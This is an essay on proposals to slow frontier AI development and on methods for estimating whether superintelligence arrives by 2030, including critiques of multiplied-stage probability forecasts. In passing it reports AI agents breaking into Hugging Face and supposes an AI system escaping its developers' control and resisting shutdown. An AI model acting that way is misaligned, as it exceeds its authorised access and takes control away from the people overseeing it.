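In a September essay, Amodei was unusually direct for the head of a leading AI company: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

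His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI quickly said it would do the same.

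In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In March 2025 it added a separate threshold for models that could cause "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause. According to Semafor, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

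By Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the current threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier the company had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own.

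Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), crossing the threshold no longer triggers an automatic stop. The policy relies instead on a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside reviews of those reports. *Time* reported in February that Anthropic also promised to delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

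In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader system for pacing development. The law would let the government block risky training and internal use as well as public releases. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones.

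Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the 60–90 day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and top-expert-dominating AI by three and a half to five months. He estimates that the 14-day wait Anthropic is trying out would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a single pretraining run would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay.

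The delays are short because the laboratory's researchers keep working during a wait, using the previous model, which is already good. Depending on how the rule defines "significantly better", a company could escape it by splitting one large improvement into several small ones.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. If superintelligence were six generations of Claude away, the waits would delay it by 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one.

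Another objection, made by Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is that the industry should not regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic, which wants to slow the race, is winning it. A limit that held every company in its current position would suit the leader. Investors did not see the November measures as a serious cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

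### Plans for a delay of years

Lifland thinks building a safe superintelligence will take many years of extra work, even with AI's help, so he wants much more than waiting periods. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

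The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail how an agreement might work. In this scenario, which the group calls Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but American and Chinese action delays it until 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios reports that the group thinks people can postpone superintelligence until the world is ready but cannot prevent it permanently.

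One reader who commented on the announcement doubted that the plan was politically feasible, because it seems to need American leaders who, by 2028, accept that there is a race to superintelligence and see AI policy as inseparable from policy towards China. The reader thought a government that alarmed might take over the AI companies instead. Government control of the laboratories could make a deal with China easier to keep, but it would also concentrate power in the way Barak fears.

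Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what to limit. Amodei prefers to block models whose safeguards are too weak for their abilities. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, and thinks disputes over individual models are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak. His limits would be easier to enforce, because officials can measure computing power but not yet a model's safety. But they are less targeted, and would also slow safety research unless the rules exempted it.

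### Arguments against delay

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would keep developing AI, which is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause. He still thinks the United States has time to take reasonable precautions, because it is ahead and has other ways to slow China down, such as export controls.

If American companies were eight months ahead, they could stop for eight months before China caught up. If they worked at half speed instead, the lead would last 16 months, but the total delay would still be only eight months. Freely downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the leaders by less than a year, so Amodei's aim of an extra year or two probably requires either Chinese cooperation or a longer lead. Theft of American methods would leave even less time.

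Lifland concludes that an international agreement is likely to be necessary. It is not known whether China would accept one. The two governments took steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is far easier to agree on than inspections of each other's data centres. Still, the Chinese government has reasons to fear a system it cannot control, and a country that is behind has less to lose from pausing development than one that is ahead.

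Delay would also postpone AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. Even if a year's delay caused all of those deaths, which is far too pessimistic, it would save more lives than were lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. This comparison counts only people alive today. Companies could also keep using existing models for medical research during a slowdown. The argument against delay is much stronger if the extra time would not make AI any safer.

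Delaying AI development might also lead some countries to continue it in secret. A country could hide 100,000 AI chips more easily than the million or so in the largest data centre. A hidden project would be more dangerous if other countries had dismantled their data centres, because it might then be the most powerful in the world. If publicly known projects continued slowly with far more chips, the hidden one would probably stay behind.

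Secret projects become more dangerous as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as they have recently, a training run that needs a million chips today would need only about 37,000 in three years. A limit on chips alone would weaken every year, which is why the 2025 proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also ban some kinds of research. Such a ban would slow the improvement in algorithms, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few researchers with a new idea than a large data centre.

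### What could bind before 2030

Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, and his term runs until January 2029. Congress could pass a law over his veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. If the next president signed one in mid-2029, an agency would still have to write rules and hire inspectors, and companies could challenge the law in court. Unless the politics change, a federal limit on AI labs' work will probably come too late to do much to delay superintelligence before the end of 2030. An agreement with China would be harder still, because both governments would have to accept it and each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

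California could act faster. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there, and SB 53 came into force about three months after the governor signed it. Unless Congress blocked it, the state could require companies to wait before using new models for AI research. Some companies might move their research elsewhere, but they could not move thousands of researchers quickly.

Voluntary measures can start at once, but those announced so far would delay AI by only weeks, and even the legal wait that Amodei proposes would delay it by less than half a year. Delays this short would leave plenty of time for superintelligence by 2030 if a superhuman AI researcher would otherwise arrive in 2027, but a five-month delay could push superintelligence into 2031 if it would otherwise arrive in the second half of 2030.

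A serious accident could change this quickly. The incidents of summer 2026 led to an accord without legal force, so a break-in that kills nobody is evidently not enough to produce binding rules. In a roughly comparable case from aviation, regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a crash killed 189 people in October 2018. When a second crash killed 157 in March 2019, the United States grounded the aircraft within three days and kept it grounded for 20 months. It could act that fast because its aviation regulator already had the power to ground aircraft. No American agency has a comparable power over AI models, which is a good reason to enact Amodei's blocking power before it is needed.

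An accident would be most likely to produce a binding limit if it caused many deaths or very large losses and investigators could trace it to a frontier model. A system that escaped its developers' control and resisted shutdown might have the same effect with fewer victims, because it would suggest that the next escape could be worse. An attack using a freely downloadable model might lead only to limits on publishing models, which would not restrict the leading laboratories. If China stole an American model or took the lead, Washington would be more likely to speed up development than to limit it.

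Governments need time to respond, so regulation is less likely to stop superintelligence in 2028 than in 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 70% chance that regulation will not derail progress over 20 years, but only four years remain before the end of 2030.

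## Combining the conditions into one probability

That 70% is one of ten estimates that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied together in June 2023 to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Theirs is the best-known attempt to combine the technical and political conditions into one probability. It is a poor guide to superintelligence by 2030, but the reasons why suggest a better method.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

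Ari Allyn-Feuer directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders is a research engineer at OpenAI who has done well in forecasting tournaments. They wrote the paper for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to be $25 an hour. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

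| Step | Chance by 2043 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
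| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

An AI-caused delay could happen if a very capable but expensive system warned people to slow down.

The five technical steps alone give about 1%:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 ≈ 0.011

The five derailment steps give about 38%:

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.38

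The low estimate comes almost entirely from doubts about the technology. Even if nothing could derail progress, the probability would be only about 1%. Someone who gave the technical steps a combined 80% chance and kept the same derailment risks would get 30%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected "stunning advancements" in AI within 20 years and gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100. Sanders also thought that a more expensive or uneven AGI was much more likely by 2043.

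### A different target

Superintelligence in a laboratory does not need robots. It could also cost far more than $25 an hour, because an AI company would pay more than that for a system better than its best researchers. Dropping those two steps raises the result from 0.4% to about 4%. Superintelligence might not need a massive expansion of chip and power production either, and dropping that step raises the result to about 9%.

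The paper's estimate falls from 9% to 0.4% because of conditions that matter for the economy but not for building AGI in a laboratory. Even the 9% is not a forecast of superintelligence, which requires more ability than the paper's AGI.

### Technical estimates that events have overtaken

The 16% for cost now looks like the least accurate of the estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from the human brain, which they thought did the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and assumed early AGI could need anywhere from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ and, by Todd's estimate, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. Each worker therefore uses about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a hundredth of the bottom of their range. If the chip costs $2 an hour, each worker costs about 20 cents an hour.

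GPT-5 cannot do nearly all human work, and a system that could do so might need much more computing power. But for the work AI already does well, it evidently needs far less computing power than their estimate for the brain.

Christiano made a similar argument in 2023 using self-driving cars, whose computers did about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. By his reading, the paper gave AI less than a 15% chance of matching a human brain by 2043 even with a thousand times that computing power. Driving uses a good part of the brain, so if the paper were right, the cars should hardly have been able to drive. Ted Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to change his estimate. The cars still handled unfamiliar roads and rare situations badly, and he thought handling them well might need far more computation.

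Other forecasts based on the brain have also given late dates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's well-known model of this kind. In 2023 Davidson added the effect of AI improving itself, which moved the model's median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, but even 2043 "now feels on the late side".

Chip supply has also grown faster than the paper's yardsticks, one of which was Nvidia growing about 50% a year, half its recent rate. This doesn't show whether the paper's 46% estimate is right, because doing nearly all the world's work would take far more chips than exist today.

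The 40% for learning has held up better. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought AI would have to learn many jobs through slow contact with the real world. Sanders pointed out that companies very rarely hire a chief executive with less than two years' experience, however clever the candidate. Models have since learned mathematics and programming extremely quickly, but nobody has shown that a model can learn to run a company as fast.

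The 60% for algorithms is also still open, though the past three years of progress are a reason to raise it.

### From twenty years to four

The derailment figure of 38% covers 20 years, but only four remain before the end of 2030. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through four years is:

0.38^(4/20) ≈ 0.82

That is a yearly risk of just under 5%. An 82% chance of avoiding derailment is much less discouraging than 38%.

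However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the risk to rise as AGI gets closer, because governments will have more reason to regulate and rival countries more reason to attack. They also think AI will make engineered pandemics more likely, though it should help to prevent natural ones. If the yearly risk over the next four years were double the paper's 20-year average, the chance of avoiding derailment would be about 68%. If all of the paper's 20-year risk fell within those four years, the chance would again be 38%.

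But Ted Sanders also accepts that AGI is much harder to derail if it can arrive early. A war in 2029 could not stop a system built by 2028, and a system due in 2028 could be delayed by a year and still arrive before the end of 2030. A single derailment percentage cannot account for this, because the probability of derailment depends on when the system would otherwise have arrived.

### The case against multiplying many steps

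In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his early warnings about AI, described what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages Trump needed to pass and given each a 50% chance. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

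A candidate who has survived four unlikely stages is probably stronger than the forecaster believed, and so more likely to survive the later ones. In principle, the forecaster can allow for this by estimating the chance that Trump passes each stage given that he passed the earlier ones. Yudkowsky thinks people adjust too little because they find it hard to imagine being that surprised.

He also points out that people tend to avoid very high and very low percentages. Many forecasters would hesitate to write 95% ten times, even when it was the right number. Ten steps at 95% multiply to 60%, compared with 11% if each step is given 80%.

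Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but said their estimates were conditional. For example, their 46% for chips and power assumes that cheap AGI is within reach. Without that assumption, they would have given a much lower figure.

Yudkowsky had also criticised the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), saying that he had used conditional estimates too and wanted to see more examples of the method failing before anyone called it a fallacy. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

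Multiplying the estimates is valid if each is conditional on the earlier steps and every step is necessary. Christiano's main objection was that not all the steps are necessary, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. For example, plentiful chips can make up for mediocre algorithms, and vice versa.

He compared the paper's method to an example with five random quantities, each with a 50% chance of being above its average. The chance that all five are above average is only 3%, but their total is above average half the time. If AGI depends on the combined effect of algorithms, chips and cost, the total is the better comparison.

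Ted Sanders replied that the paper had averaged over a wide range of computing needs. That deals with part of the objection, but not with AI research that improves algorithms and chips together. He doubted that such research would matter much at first. He thought money and chips were the real constraint, because AI companies could already hire millions of clever people and do not. But his example assumed AI that costs as much as a person, and current AI workers cost far less.

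The paper also left out events that could speed up progress. One reader suggested three, including an international race and an investment boom, and gave each a 5% chance of putting AGI back on track. This raised the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. The authors agreed that this was reasonable.

But this method can mislead in the opposite direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a forecaster can make almost anything seem likely by listing enough alternative routes. If ten possible boosts each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 40%. A reader who would reject a single 40% estimate might accept all ten 5% estimates.

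### Linked risks, and delays that do not matter

The derailment risks may also be linked. The table shows how much that could change the 38%, assuming each of the paper's figures is the overall risk from one cause.

| How the five risks are related | Chance that none derails progress |
|---|---|
| They overlap as much as possible | 70% |
| They are independent | 38% |
| They never happen together | 15% |

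War, depression and disease can lead to one another, so the true figure probably lies between the first two rows. Ted Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent. A reader objected that the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were causally connected. The formal reply was that each estimate in the paper already assumes the other derailments have not happened. If so, multiplying the estimates is correct, but they are harder to make because the historical record does not separate the causes neatly.

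Christiano's other complaint, the one that matters most for 2030, was about how the paper treated events like a war over Taiwan. He argued that such a war would make AGI harder to build, not impossible, so it should add time to the forecast instead of counting as a failure. Ted Sanders answered that the paper's percentages were the odds of a war or depression that delayed AGI past 2043, not the odds of any war or depression. He thought losing TSMC would delay AGI by a few years. If AGI was likely to come only in the last five or ten years before 2043, that delay might have an even chance of pushing it past the deadline.

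This is a consistent answer for someone who expects AGI to arrive late or not at all, but it means that people with earlier forecasts can't use the paper's numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40% and the chance that war derails AGI at 30%, so by their estimates about three-quarters of such wars would prevent AGI from arriving by then. For someone who expects AGI in 2028, that share should be much smaller.

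### Starting from dates and adding delays

A better calculation starts with the dates when superintelligence might arrive if nothing delayed it. It then adds possible delays, each with a probability and a length, and counts how often superintelligence still arrives by the end of 2030.

The starting dates must come from forecasts that don't already include the delays, such as the AI Futures Project's August forecasts. Its November forecasts, read literally, already include the risk of a crash or a war, so adding delays for those events would count them twice.

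The starting forecast also has to be for superintelligence rather than an earlier milestone. Brendan Halstead, one of the August forecasters, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%. He had lowered it from his model's 70%, which seemed too confident. In a quarter of his simulated futures, he also made the step from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI take at least six months, in case the model had missed a bottleneck. If he gave the rest of the path to superintelligence a 70% chance of being complete by the end of 2030 (an invented figure), his starting probability for superintelligence would be roughly 42%.

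The numbers in the next example are also invented. The example has three forecasters who disagree about how fast undisturbed progress would be.

| Chance of superintelligence without delays | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 25% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Middle forecaster | 8% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| Late forecaster | 1% | 4% | 9% | 15% |

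Suppose there is a 30% chance of a financial crash that delays superintelligence by one year, a 10% chance of a war over Taiwan that delays it by two, and a 10% chance of a binding slowdown that delays it by at least four. Suppose also that the three are independent and that their delays add up. The risk of a pandemic is too small to change the result much.

With a one-year delay, superintelligence arrives by the end of 2030 only if it would otherwise have arrived by the end of 2029. The calculation for the middle forecaster follows.

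| What happens | Total delay | Chance | Chance of arriving in time anyway | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 56.7% | 50% | 28.4% |
| Crash only | 1 year | 24.3% | 37% | 9.0% |
| War only | 2 years | 6.3% | 22% | 1.4% |
| Crash and war | 3 years | 2.7% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Binding slowdown, with or without the others | 4 years or more | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The contributions add up to 39%. Treating every delay as a failure would leave only the first row, 28%. The other 11 percentage points come from futures in which a delay occurs but superintelligence still arrives in time.

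Even 39% is slightly too low for these assumptions, because the example lets every event cause its full delay, however late it happens.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for the middle forecaster. The last row replaces that forecaster's starting dates with those of the other two.

| Assumption | Changed to | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash, 30% | 15% or 60% | 41% or 35% |
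| Length of the delay from a crash, 1 year | 6 months or 2 years | 41% or 35% |
| Chance of a war over Taiwan, 10% | 5% or 20% | 40% or 36% |
| Chance of a binding slowdown, 10% | 5% or 20% | 41% or 35% |
| Starting dates | early or late forecaster | 62% or 11% |

Halving or doubling any single risk changes the probability by only a few percentage points, while changing the starting dates changes it by about 50. The disagreement about superintelligence by 2030 is therefore mostly about how fast AI would advance if nothing delayed it. A better estimate of the Taiwan risk would not bring the early and late forecasters much closer together.

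Delays also reduce the late forecaster's probability by a larger fraction, more than a quarter compared with about a sixth for the early forecaster. This is because most of the late forecaster's successes fall in 2029 and 2030, when even a short delay can push them past the deadline.

Links between a crash and a war hardly change the result. If every war caused a crash but the overall chance of a crash stayed at 30%, the middle forecaster would get 39% or 40%, depending on whether the two delays added up or overlapped. The method can also include events that speed up progress. If the middle forecaster gives superintelligence a 57% chance by the end of 2031 without delays, a 10% chance that a government race brings it forward by a year raises the result by about one percentage point.

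The estimate would change much more if fast progress itself made a slowdown more likely. Superintelligence by 2030 requires very rapid progress, which is likely to bring more accidents and more alarm. Suppose the chance of a binding slowdown is 30% instead of 10% in the futures where superintelligence would otherwise arrive by the end of 2030. The middle forecaster's answer then falls from 39% to 30%. In slower futures, a slowdown doesn't change the result, because superintelligence would miss the date anyway. A forecaster should therefore estimate how likely governments are to act if AI is visibly within a year or two of superintelligence, rather than how likely they are to act in general.
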